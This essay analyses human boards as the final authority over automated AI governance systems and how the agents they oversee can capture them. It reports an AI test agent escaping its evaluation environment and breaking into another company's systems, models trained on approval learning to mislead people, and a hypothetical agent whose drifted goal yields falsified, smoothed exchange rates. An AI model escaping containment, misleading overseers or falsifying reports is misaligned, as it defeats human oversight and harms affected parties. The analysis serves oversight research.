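# Human fiduciary boards as the final authority over automated AI governance, and how they can fail

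## Why the chain of oversight is made to end with people

An AI agent that moves money between banks can make mistakes or cheat, so it has to be checked. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from the NetX Foundation, proposes a design for a network of AI agents, called NetX, in which other software does most of the checking. A contract on a blockchain freezes the payment agent when its behaviour strays too far from its past record. Enforcement agents gather the logs and impose penalties. Because they might punish selectively, they are investigated by Internal Affairs, a governance agent, meaning an AI-run body that makes, checks or enforces rules for other agents. Other governance agents, called Constitutional Guardians, test each proposed rule against the charter (the system's highest written rules), and a body called Guardian Accountability audits the Guardians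 for bias and inconsistency. Ruan envisages more than sixty of these bodies, many of which exist only to audit another one.

A new auditor could oversee Guardian Accountability, but that would raise the question of who audits the new auditor. This is the oversight regress, in which every overseer seems to need another overseer.

Any finite system of oversight must contain either a loop or a body that nothing inside the system oversees. If every body had an overseer inside the system, tracing from an agent to its overseer, then to that overseer's overseer, and so on would eventually lead back to a body already passed. Ruan wants designers to verify that the finished system has no "authority cycles", and counts monitoring as a form of authority alongside suspension and override, which rules out the loop. At least one body must therefore sit at the top with no overseer inside the system. In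 Ruan's design this is meant to be a human fiduciary board, a group of people who have the final say over an automated governance system and owe duties of care and loyalty to those it serves. Ruan writes that the regress has "a constitutional answer in design but not a formal proof", but the argument above is a proof if it only has to show that the chain stops. Giving a reason to trust whatever sits at the top is harder, and this kind of argument can't provide one.

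### Five places to stop

Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing rules for self-interested people, spent his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), on this problem. He separates the game that the rules describe from the "true game", which also contains the moves people can make by breaking the rules. Enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. A second guard can deter the first from taking bribes, but the second guard can break the rules too, and Hurwicz notes that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Economists sometimes call a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, self-enforcing, but Hurwicz objects that the usual analysis looks only at permitted strategies. The same problem arises in NetX, where agents post a deposit and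 forfeit it for misconduct, because the deposit deters nobody unless the bodies that confiscate it do their job.

His conclusion is still fairly optimistic. He sees several ways to solve the problem, and they correspond closely to the choices available to someone designing a system of AI agents.

Fixed code resembles what Hurwicz considers perhaps the least important of them, the physical device. His example is a car-park mechanism that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by an unauthorised exit, with no guard who could be bribed. Similarly, NetX's software automatically rejects any proposal that violates the core safety rules, the part of the charter that ordinary votes may not weaken. In Ruan's hypothetical example of a cross-border settlement, code freezes a compliance agent eleven seconds after a corrupted sanctions list reaches it, faster than any committee could act. But the car-park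 mechanism works because "leaving by this exit" needs no interpretation. Ruan concedes that specifying "human interest" precisely enough for automatic enforcement is an open research problem, and describes the present charter as a working approximation that governance will refine. Whoever refines the charter therefore has authority over what the code enforces.

Hurwicz also describes a ring of three guards with nobody at the top. The first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. The ring depends almost entirely on his condition that watching a guard makes that guard honest. Three guards who agreed to split the treasure would form the same ring but fail the condition. Governance agents that run on the same underlying model could fail it without any agreement, because they could share a blind spot. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability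 Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, proposes "engineered heterogeneity", under which the process that proposes an action is never its only approver and auditor. A ring of AI inspectors would need at least that. Ruan's ban on authority cycles would exclude even such a ring, perhaps needlessly. Bodies that can suspend each other may deadlock, but this cannot happen if they can only inspect each other and publish the results. A ban limited to powers of command would therefore allow mutual inspection.

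Hurwicz offers elections as his answer to people who doubt that honest officials exist. If the guards are corrupt and their supervisors tolerate it, voters can remove the supervisors, and they have a reason to, because the law in question protects them. The nearest thing to an electorate in NetX is the stakeholders who lock up the system's tokens and receive votes in a decentralised autonomous organisation, a body that takes decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain. Ruan acknowledges that the locked tokens work as a performance bond and not as political consent. Hurwicz relies on the voters being the people whom the guards protect, but a NetX customer whose transfer an agent wrongly blocks may own no tokens and so have no vote. Ruan also foresees vote-buying, concentrated holdings and voting schemes that decay into plutocracy or apathy. In any case, token holders do not have the final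 say, because no vote can override the charter's most basic constraints.

Giving an outside regulator the final say would put the top of the chain of oversight outside the system. But a regulator could hardly handle everyday appeals from thousands of agents, and regulators have overseers of their own.

That leaves a human board. Hurwicz coined the word "intervenor" for the kind of person who can end the regress: someone whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who has the power, money or standing to discourage it in others. He thinks such people are "rare, but not non-existent", and that well-run societies try to pick judges and rulers from among them. Ambition can also end the regress. In one of his cases, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Unelected judicial officials higher up ran a sting operation, which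 advanced their careers and protected them from blame. On this account, a board ends the regress only if its members are honest by disposition or stand to gain by exposing wrongdoing below them. Ruan's selection rule tests for neither. The board consists of core team members, directors and core scientists of the NetX Foundation, and the current framework has no term limits, rotation or outside accountability for them.

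### What the arguments for people establish

Ruan's own reason for choosing humans is that constitutional decisions are "value-laden". For example, an amendment might let payment agents release suspicious transfers sooner. One governance agent, which the NetX design includes, can test whether the wording contradicts an existing clause. Another can estimate how many more fraudulent transfers would slip through and how many honest customers would get their money on time. Neither result determines how much additional fraud is acceptable in exchange for faster payments.

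This is a good argument for basing the standard on human values, but a weaker one for making people the judges, because an AI system might apply those values competently, for instance by estimating what the affected customers would choose if they knew the facts. The case for human judges also needs the premise that nobody should rely on such an estimate until people have confirmed it, which seems reasonable for now given Ruan's admission about specifying human interest. Even then, the argument doesn't show that the judges should be a board. If the question is whose values count, a referendum or a randomly chosen panel of citizens has a better claim than a foundation's scientists. The advantage of a board is practical, since a handful of people can read a long impact assessment, question whoever prepared it and give reasons for their decision.

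Another argument for ending the chain with people is that they can face consequences. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, observes that people with delegated power know they may lose their future if they misuse it. A model has no career or professional standing to lose, and prison cannot deter it. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down after an incident, but this changes an artefact without putting pressure on a decision-maker beforehand. DeBardeleben's example is the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI test agent escaped its evaluation environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. No person directed each step, but people had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed. Only they and their organisation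 could face the consequences.

DeBardeleben grants that a future model might care about its own survival or reputation, and so could be deterred, but doubts that anyone should want this. A system with a strong interest in keeping its position has a reason to resist shutdown and hide its defects, so trying to recreate punishment could produce evasion rather than deterrence.

The asymmetry is real, but its importance depends on whether somebody can impose the consequences. The threat of a lawsuit, for example, depends on who may sue and for what. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) points out, in a discussion of data governance, that company directors owe their fiduciary duties to shareholders and not to the people whose data the company holds. The blocked customer might likewise find that the board owed its duties to someone else. A board whose members nobody can remove also loses much of the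 advantage that people have over models. And the argument supports having identifiable humans at any level, not boards in particular. One named officer is easier to blame than nine directors who voted together. The reason to have nine is that they are harder to bribe, which is unrelated to the difference between humans and machines.

Only the argument from company law supports a board in particular. Section 141(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, which governs many of the largest American companies, requires every director to be a natural person, so a Delaware corporation cannot appoint an AI model as a director. Section 141(a) places the company's business under the board's direction, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Directors may delegate, within limits. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, cites the legal scholar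 Katja Langenbucher's view that a board which delegates decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it, or it fails in its fiduciary obligations. Passador and Montagnani, in *Fiduciary Duties and the Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, would go further. Courts ordinarily defer to directors who acted in good faith and on an informed basis. Passador and Montagnani would keep that protection only for directors who can show that they questioned the AI systems they relied on, and would widen the duty of loyalty to cover interests embedded in a vendor's software. They base these two "novel" duties on their reading of where the EU's AI Act leads, as the Act does not formally address boards.

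The Delaware rule is a shallow justification for ending the chain with people. It sets out who may be a director today, and the legislature can amend it. It binds only Delaware corporations, so it may not cover a committee that exists only under a blockchain protocol's charter. More importantly, it settles only who has the formal right to decide, so human directors who approve whatever an AI system recommends still satisfy section 141(b).

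Legitimacy is harder to assess. The argument is that people will accept a painful decision from other people that they would reject from a machine, and that a system which needs their cooperation cannot ignore this. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026), a critic of transferring power to AI, describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the general public, which is some sign of this attitude. But people who dislike rule by AI do not necessarily consent to rule by whichever humans are available. Acceptance usually depends partly on having chosen the rulers, or at least being able to dismiss them, and Ruan acknowledges that more theory is needed on when all participants would assent to the system's decisions. Legitimacy therefore counts in favour of an elected body, but is close to neutral between a self-appointed foundation board and a well-run machine.

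### "Least-bad", and final in what sense

Ruan defends the board modestly, arguing that every governance system requires a "terminal anchor" and that human judgment remains "the least-bad option for value-laden constitutional decisions". The first claim follows from the structure of the oversight chain, but it doesn't establish what the anchor should be. The second is partly right, because code cannot interpret, rings can collude, and token holders are the wrong electorate. People do look like the least-bad choice for deciding which values the charter should contain.

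In Ruan's design, the board does more than approve amendments to the charter. It also ratifies governance agents whose authority crosses jurisdictions, reviews decisions about creating and retiring governance agents, confirms authoritative readings of unclear charter provisions and hears appeals of last resort. Many of these tasks are technical. An appeal may depend on whether an auditing agent applied the same test to two similar cases, and calling the board's decisions "value-laden" gives no reason to think that people would judge this better. The claim that people are the least-bad final authority therefore supports only part of the board's role. Ruan fairly describes the board as a "pragmatic starting point" and its limitations as the most significant unresolved theoretical challenge in the architecture.

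It is also unclear whether the board has final authority. Ruan's research plan calls the board the "terminal node" of the accountability chain. A few lines later, it gives the same title to the Constitutional Alignment Engine, software that checks rules for consistency with the charter, and Ruan asks designers to define when the engine may override the board. Suppose the engine blocks a board decision because it conflicts with a clause of the charter. If the voters and the board can then amend the clause, people keep final authority and the engine only delays them. But if the charter makes the clause unamendable, the block stands, and final authority belongs to whoever wrote the clause, possibly years earlier. Ruan doesn't choose between these options. This is probably the most consequential gap in the design, because the choice determines whether final authority rests with people or with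 the text of the charter.

Elsewhere Ruan places the end of the chain outside the architecture, in regulatory oversight and audit by civil society, and adds that all existing governance systems work this way. This is compatible with a final board if "final" means only that no body inside NetX could overturn the board's decisions. Outsiders could still hold its members responsible for their conduct. But the arrangement provides no way to undo a decision, which matters when thousands of agents act on a new rule within minutes. It also leaves the regress unsolved, because it passes the problem of overseeing the board to public institutions, and Hurwicz's account of why those work ends with voters.

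### The case for letting AI decide

Fagan makes the opposing case from law and economics. One example is a company that sells automated tax preparation, using software that scans the tax code and updates its own advice. At first, the directors might have to decide whether human specialists should double-check the updates. Once the software outperforms the specialists, Fagan argues, the directors could meet their duties by making sure it stays better, perhaps just by confirming that someone has installed the latest version. Fagan says machines may also come to do monitoring better, so the need for human oversight "will erode" there too.

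For a large share of what the NetX board does, this seems right. If a governance agent detects inconsistent rulings more reliably than a director can, the director's review adds delay and some new errors. But the argument fails where there is no agreed answer to check against. Arithmetic has one and tax advice mostly does, but a charter amendment that trades fraud against delay does not. Fagan's own example also contains a second difficulty, which is that somebody has to establish that the software is still better than the humans. If another machine does that, somebody has to check that machine too.

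A bolder version of the argument for handing over control is based on results. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others think it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control of work such as curing disease or averting disasters after AI has proved better at it. Supporters of this view cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less if the statistics show that the cars are safer. The argument has force because people are harmed when a worse human decision-maker stays in charge. It works best where everyone accepts the measure, as with road deaths. On constitutional questions, people disagree about which measure to use, and a system that scores well on a measure it chose itself has not shown that it governs better.

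### The dispute of November 2026

These positions came into the open among the heads of the leading AI companies in the autumn of 2026. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." OpenAI published the lecture on 18 November as Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own. A week earlier, Teslo (2026) described in *Handing over humanity* an unnamed builder at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity. The builder said he did not prefer this outcome but feared extinction more.

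On 25 November Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Rivals had already begun to object in public, without naming the company. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Mills also quoted a February 2026 interview in which Amodei said of decisions where lives are at stake that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills included Amodei's view that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people make worse decisions, and a company spokesperson's statement that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

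Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Castro notes that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month. Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic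 chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks, and Williams argued on 5 December that support for a handover can still reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

None of the three executives publicly defends giving AI final authority over society. But they are commercial rivals with a hostile public to reassure, so their agreement is weak evidence about what any of them would build. The most useful point in the exchange is Amodei's distinction between completing a task, as an agent does when it settles a payment, and governing, as a board does when it amends the charter. Governance agents show the limits of this distinction. An agent that drafts the amendment, tests it against existing clauses and writes the assessment the board will read is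 also completing a task, yet it may leave the board little to decide.

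## How a board loses control to those who inform it

Ruan describes a hypothetical agent that converts ledger entries into a common currency. After thousands of cycles, its goal has drifted towards reducing the number of mismatches that need investigating, and its exchange rates have become slightly false and unusually smooth. Enforcement agents detect that the rates vary too little, and an investigating agent assembles the logs into a case file. The board and the Constitutional Guardians conclude from the file that the charter lacked a rule against such smoothing. A proposed rule would set a minimum variance. Before the board ratifies it, one governance agent checks it for conflicts with existing clauses and another confirms that it fits the charter's purpose.

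The board makes the final decision, but everything it knows about the case comes from the bodies it oversees. A director who doubts the remedy can ask for a second analysis, but a governance agent will write that too. If the first few of these analyses agree with the original reports, sensible directors will probably stop requesting more.

A board is captured when it keeps its formal powers but the bodies it oversees in effect make its decisions. This can happen without anyone bribing or deceiving the directors. Ruan expects capture to come as governance agents multiply. The information asymmetry (the overseen bodies know things that the board cannot readily find out) may then become "structurally insurmountable". Disputes will depend on technical details that directors cannot follow, resulting in "de facto delegation" to the agents under review. Lack of time makes this worse, but more time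 would not help directors who cannot follow the details.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The paper's examples include a board of directors and its management.

In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical until somebody studies them, and at least one would be very bad for each party. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth b to him. Their interests partly overlap, so she can expect αB if his favourite goes ahead, and he can expect βb if hers does, where α and β lie between 0 and 1. The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and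 the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder, but each further increase takes much more effort than the last.

A superior who has studied the options picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate has studied them, she accepts his proposal, because it is worth αB to her on average, while doing nothing is worth zero and choosing blindly could be disastrous. If she is informed with probability E and he is informed with probability e, her expected payoff, before subtracting her effort, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. For example, if directors understand one amendment in ten and a reviewing agent understands nine in ten, the agent decides 81% of cases, even though the directors have the right to overrule it in all of them.

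In the model, the superior's gain from studying a little harder is proportional to (1 − αe)B. With a mediocre adviser who shares half her interests (e = 0.5, α = 0.5), that comes to 0.75B. With an excellent adviser who shares nearly all of them (e = 0.95, α = 0.9), it falls to about 0.15B. So a board with a better adviser will reasonably read less. Having more directors can weaken the incentive further. Aghion and Tirole note that superiors intervene less when they share the benefits of intervening, and a director who does all the work of studying an amendment gets only a fraction of the credit.

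None of this is irrational, and Aghion and Tirole don't treat it as a failure. A subordinate works harder to find good projects when he expects to be overruled less often, which can leave his superior better off. This benefit probably matters much less with software, since an AI agent doesn't obviously reduce its effort when a board rejects its advice.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes the superior knows α. A real board must estimate how far its advisers share its aims, and much of its evidence comes from reports those advisers wrote. Suppose the board believes α is 0.9 when it is 0.3. It should then study as if the gain were about 0.7B, nearly five times what it believes, but it cannot tell this from the reports.

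The model still leaves the board some leverage. The superior approves blindly because she expects any proposal from an informed subordinate to be at least as good as doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some proposals would leave her worse off than doing nothing, she can withhold approval until the subordinate discloses evidence that rules those out. This requires what they call hard information, which the recipient can verify at once and at no cost, whereas soft information amounts to a suggestion. A board that can tolerate the existing charter can therefore insist on hard evidence before it changes anything. Its position is weaker when waiting is harmful, for instance because a fraud will continue until an amendment passes.

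### Why the better informed keep quiet

A subordinate may also choose how much to tell his superior. Aghion and Tirole extend the model by letting him share information that makes her own research easier, which makes her more likely to choose for herself. If she chooses, his expected benefit is βb, where β measures how closely their interests match. If she remains uninformed, he has a chance e of getting his own favourite, worth b. He therefore gains from sharing only if β is greater than e. A more competent adviser has a higher e, so his interests must match hers more closely before he has a reason to inform her. If e is 0.95, for example, β must exceed 0.95.

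Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, find a similar problem in boards that both advise and monitor a chief executive. The executive knows which set of projects the company ought to be looking at, and the directors can learn the details only once they know where to look. Telling them gets the executive better advice, but it also makes them more likely to interfere. The earlier working paper, Adams and Ferreira (2005), gives the exact condition for disclosure:

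V₀ − V₁ ≥ I × V₁ × (b − V₁)

V₀ measures the executive's uncertainty about the best project without the board's advice, and V₁ measures the uncertainty that remains after advice from an informed board, so the left side is the value of the advice. On the right, I is the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and b is now the value the executive places on staying in control. I × V₁ is the additional monitoring that disclosure brings, and b − V₁ is the executive's loss from that monitoring, net of the benefit of informed directors choosing better projects. If the executive values control enough, there is a level of independence above which the inequality fails and the executive tells the board nothing.

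Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board, and this result becomes stronger as the information gap grows. When directors have very little chance of learning the facts themselves, shareholders in the model never choose a board so strict that the executive stops talking to it. This counts against trying to counter capture simply by appointing tougher directors.

How far this applies to AI agents depends on what corresponds to b. An executive wants control for reasons of pride and career. A governance agent may not want control, but its training could have much the same effect. If developers reward a reviewing agent when amendments pass smoothly, they favour reports that raise few questions, just as Ruan's currency agent drifted towards rates that raised few exceptions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that the economics of delegation describes the problems of AI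 agents well, including information asymmetry and loyalty. The usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may work less well on systems whose decisions people cannot interpret.

Adams and Ferreira explain that a board can't simply punish an executive for silence, because part-time directors may not know what information they need. Complete logs don't solve this problem. Software can't refuse to hand over its records as easily as an executive can, and NetX agents leave hardware-signed logs. But the directors receive millions of entries, and they still depend on an agent to tell them which ones matter.

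### Evidence from company boards

If information limits what directors can do, outside directors should help most at companies that are easy to understand. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, tested this using a change in American rules. Companies normally choose their own directors, so a correlation between outside directors and profits doesn't show which caused the other. Between 1999 and 2003, the stock exchanges and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required listed companies to have audit committees made up only of independent directors, and then boards with an independent majority. Companies that had not complied by 2000 had to add outsiders. Duchin and colleagues compared the change in these companies' performance up to 2005 with the change at companies that already complied.

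They measured the cost of information by how many stock analysts followed a company, how much the analysts' earnings forecasts disagreed and how wrong those forecasts turned out to be. Averaged over all companies, adding outsiders had no detectable effect. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, reports the results for the two extreme quarters of the sample, which go in opposite directions:

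| Change associated with a 10% increase in the share of independent directors | Lowest information costs | Highest information costs |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +1.3% | −1.7% |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the cost of replacing the assets) | +8.1% | −15.8% |
| Annual stock return | +3.8% | −2.4% |

This is good evidence by the standards of research on boards, because regulators, not the companies, caused the change. The loss at opaque companies is striking because it suggests that uninformed outsiders can do harm, not just fail to help. Duchin and colleagues also controlled for directors' expertise, such as a financial or academic background, and found that it had no statistically significant effect on performance.

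Tung raises two doubts about the measure. Companies influence what analysts know, so they are partly responsible for how hard it is to get information about them. And directors see far more than analysts do, so a board may understand a company that baffles the market. Profit, which Duchin and colleagues measured, is also different from the protection of a charter. Still, a director would find a system of sixty governance agents harder to understand than almost any company in the sample, and the result gives some reason to doubt that outside members alone would help.

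Directors can also go easy on executives they feel they understand. Tung describes a study by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. It examined directors who counted as independent but shared a background with the chief executive, such as military service, a home region or an academic discipline. Among companies with independent audit committees, chief executives received bonuses about $734,000 larger when at least one committee member had such ties, compared with an average bonus of $2.6 million across the sample. Hwang and Kim did not control for some other known social influences, such as whether the chief executive took the job before the directors joined the board, so the ties may not account for the whole difference.

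### What a clean report tells the board

Consider a board that relies on one reviewing agent. Suppose 5% of proposed amendments are harmful, and the agent never flags a harmless one. A careful reviewer catches 90% of the harmful amendments and a careless one catches 10%. Over 1,000 amendments, the board would see this:

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful amendments flagged, out of 50 | 45 | 5 |
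| Clean reports | 955 | 995 |
| Harmful amendments among the clean reports | 5 | 45 |
| Chance that a cleared amendment is harmful | 0.5% | 4.5% |

An amendment cleared by the careless reviewer is about nine times as likely to be harmful as one cleared by the careful reviewer. But the board can hardly tell the two apart from day to day, because it receives a clean report 95.5% of the time from the careful reviewer and 99.5% of the time from the careless one. If anything, the system looks healthier under the careless reviewer because more of the reports are clean.

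If the board knew that 5% of amendments were harmful, a long enough record would distinguish the careful reviewer from the careless one. Over 100 amendments, the careful reviewer would have about a 1% chance of raising no flags, against about 61% for the careless one. But the board doesn't know that figure. It sees only the rate of flags, which is the share of amendments that are harmful multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches. A careful reviewer would flag 0.5% of amendments, the same as the careless one, if only about 0.6% were harmful. So the board can't tell from the reports whether the system is safe and well reviewed or dangerous and badly reviewed. Ruan's enforcement agents could catch the currency agent because they knew roughly how much exchange rates ought to vary. There is no comparable figure for how many amendments are likely to be harmful.

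The board could get around this by planting amendments it knows to be harmful. Out of 20, the careful reviewer should catch about 18 and the careless one about 2. This would expose plain incompetence quickly. It would be less informative about harms the directors could not have thought of, or about a reviewer that can recognise a test.

Ruan's design relies on several reviewers, which is safer than relying on one only if they don't all miss the same harmful changes. If three reviewers each miss 20% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same change only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If they share one blind spot, they all miss the same 20%, and the second and third reviewers add nothing.

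Partial independence helps less than one might expect. Suppose half of each check's misses come from a shared blind spot, so that 10% of harmful changes always get past all three, and the remaining misses are independent. About 10.1% of harmful changes then get through. Adding a fourth check of the same kind lowers this to about 10.0%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the blind spot, so adding reviewers who share it barely reduces the total.

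Ruan claims that the design prevents capture by placing the overseer and the overseen in separate institutional "cells". Separation on an organisation chart does prevent an agent from reviewing its own work, but the agents' errors won't be independent if they run on the same underlying model, learned from similar data or read the same case file. The board will still naturally feel surer with three matching reports than with one.

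Company law could reward a board for collecting such reports. The legal scholars Montagnani and Passador worry that the paperwork encouraged by the EU's AI Act may turn oversight into what the sociologist Michael Power called "rituals of verification", with documentation replacing judgment. Their argument is legal and includes no data on how directors use AI-written material. But it does identify a perverse incentive, because three matching reports on file would help directors defend themselves even if the reports were poor.

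### Weak judges and strong advisers

AI researchers have studied the same relationship by having a judge rule on advice from a better-informed or more capable model. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges answered questions about a story they could not read. Two copies of a stronger model that could read the story argued for different answers and could support their claims with verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

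Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind got more mixed results that year in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. A board reading one agent's assessment is closer to consultancy, which did worse than debate on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. But debate clearly beat having the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The results were mixed on tasks where the judge was less capable than the debaters but had the same documents. This is a problem for boards, because directors can get more documents more easily than they can become more capable.

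In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how the success of oversight declines as the gap in ability grows. They rated overseers and the systems they oversee on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. At that gap, they estimated oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game and about 10% of the time in a game about finding a hidden backdoor in code. These estimates already allowed for chains of intermediate overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger one. The models in all three studies are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact percentages are dated. But board members don't improve with each new model release, so the gap in ability is widening in practice.

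Advisers can also become more convincing without becoming more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed this in models trained on human approval. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people working under a time limit accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Training a reviewing agent on directors' satisfaction with its reports would create the same pressure.

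### When the board cannot evaluate the system at all

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar mental ability. Rost considers an extreme gap in that ability and asks what happens when a superintelligent system holds limited authority over people.

Accountability normally has several parts that can compensate for each other: officials can disclose their reasoning, they may have to justify it to somebody, and they can face sanctions. A secretive central bank, for example, may still have to testify before legislators who can replace its leaders. This works because legislators, with help from staff economists, can check for themselves whether inflation is on target. If they couldn't, they would learn nothing from disclosure, could not assess testimony, and would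 not know when to dismiss anyone.

Rost finds that legitimacy also depends on the ability to evaluate the system independently. In the tradition of the philosopher John Rawls, political power is legitimate only if citizens can assess the reasons for its use, and they can't assess reasons they are unable to follow. The same goes for freedom from domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit says requires that people can effectively contest what the powerful do. So legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination all fail together once overseers cannot evaluate the system independently, even though they look like separate protections.

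A board could instead judge the system by its results, just as people trust doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, provided the patients recover. Rost grants that this is the most promising approach, but notes that a far more capable system could anticipate and influence the measures by which people judge it. People might also have to rely on the system to determine whether those measures still track what they care about.

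The argument is persuasive about the extreme case, partly because of how Rost defines it. Rost calls the gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain the usual mechanisms, so it is unsurprising that those mechanisms fail. Rost answers a different charge of circularity, that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn any superhuman ruler, by arguing that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, while a secret risk-scoring program used in American criminal sentencing partly fails the one for legitimacy. But this doesn't establish how close any actual board is to the extreme case, which surely differs from task to task.

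Rost also considers only a single system and concedes that several systems checking each other might change some of the conclusions. NetX has several, though how much they help depends on whether their errors are independent. Sanctions weaken less than the board's other controls because a board can replace an agent it doesn't understand, but it loses a reliable way to tell which agent to replace.

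### Where checking is easier than producing

Overseers don't always need to match the ability of the systems they oversee, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number may take enormous effort, but anyone with a calculator program can check them in a moment. Rost acknowledges that weaker supervisors can partially oversee stronger models, and this is one reason they can.

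Machine-checked proofs extend the principle a long way. A proof checker is a relatively simple program that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. A board could demand a proof that, under an amended rule, no sequence of instructions lets one payment agent release more than a set sum without a second approval. The directors would need to understand the statement being proved, but not the thousands of lines behind it. They could rely on the proof even if the agent that wrote it was dishonest or far cleverer than they were. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the proof turns soft information into hard information. Proof checking also helps with correlated errors, because a proof checker doesn't share a language model's weaknesses.

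The proof establishes only the statement that somebody wrote down. If the amendment lets one company register two agents, that company may give both approvals, and the theorem will still be true. The directors have to notice that the statement doesn't capture what they intended, and they may be relying on a governance agent to translate it for them. Many of the charter's aims have no such statement to prove, as Ruan concedes about "human interest".

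Outside formal proof, how much easier it is to check a report than to produce it depends on the kind of report. A warning is usually easy to check. An agent that flags an amendment can attach an example, such as a series of payments that would empty a customer's account, and the board can have someone run it on a test system. A clean report has no such example, so to confirm that the reviewer overlooked nothing, the board would have to repeat the whole search it delegated. Debate helps because it gives a second agent a reason to look for the example that the first one left out, as long as the second agent can see it. Nearly all the reports that reach a board will be clean, so most of its checking will be the hard kind.

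Value judgments cause a different problem. When an amendment would release suspicious transfers sooner, directors need no special ability to weigh fraud against speed, but they depend on others to tell them what the trade-off involves. An assessment might compare the expected fraud with the average delay and omit the fact that most of the delay falls on a small group of customers sending wages abroad. Every figure in it could be correct and pass an independent check, and the directors would still choose in good faith without knowing who bears most of the delay.

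## How the number of decisions outgrows human attention

Directors who receive honest reports and understand them all can still run out of time. Ruan treats this lack of time as a separate failure from capture and expects it to become a bottleneck as the system grows from about sixty governance agents to thousands.

One of Ruan's examples shows how much work a small dispute can create. A compliance agent holds up a €340,000 payment to a Brazilian commodity trader because of a critical press report from 2023. The trader's lawyers object that their client has since resolved the problem. A panel of three people spends three days on the case, finds that the agent applied the written rule correctly, releases the payment anyway and recommends an exception to the rule. Three governance agents check the exception, which changes one rule for one company's currency settlements, and the human board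 must approve it before it takes effect.

### The arithmetic of a board's month

Suppose a board sits for C hours a month, and each of N governance agents sends it r matters a month. The time it can give each matter, in minutes, is

60C / (N × r)

Ruan gives no figures for the board's hours or caseload. This example assumes that the board works 40 hours a month, which is generous for people with other jobs, and receives one matter from each agent every two months (r = 0.5).

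| Governance agents | Matters per month | Minutes per matter |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 80 |
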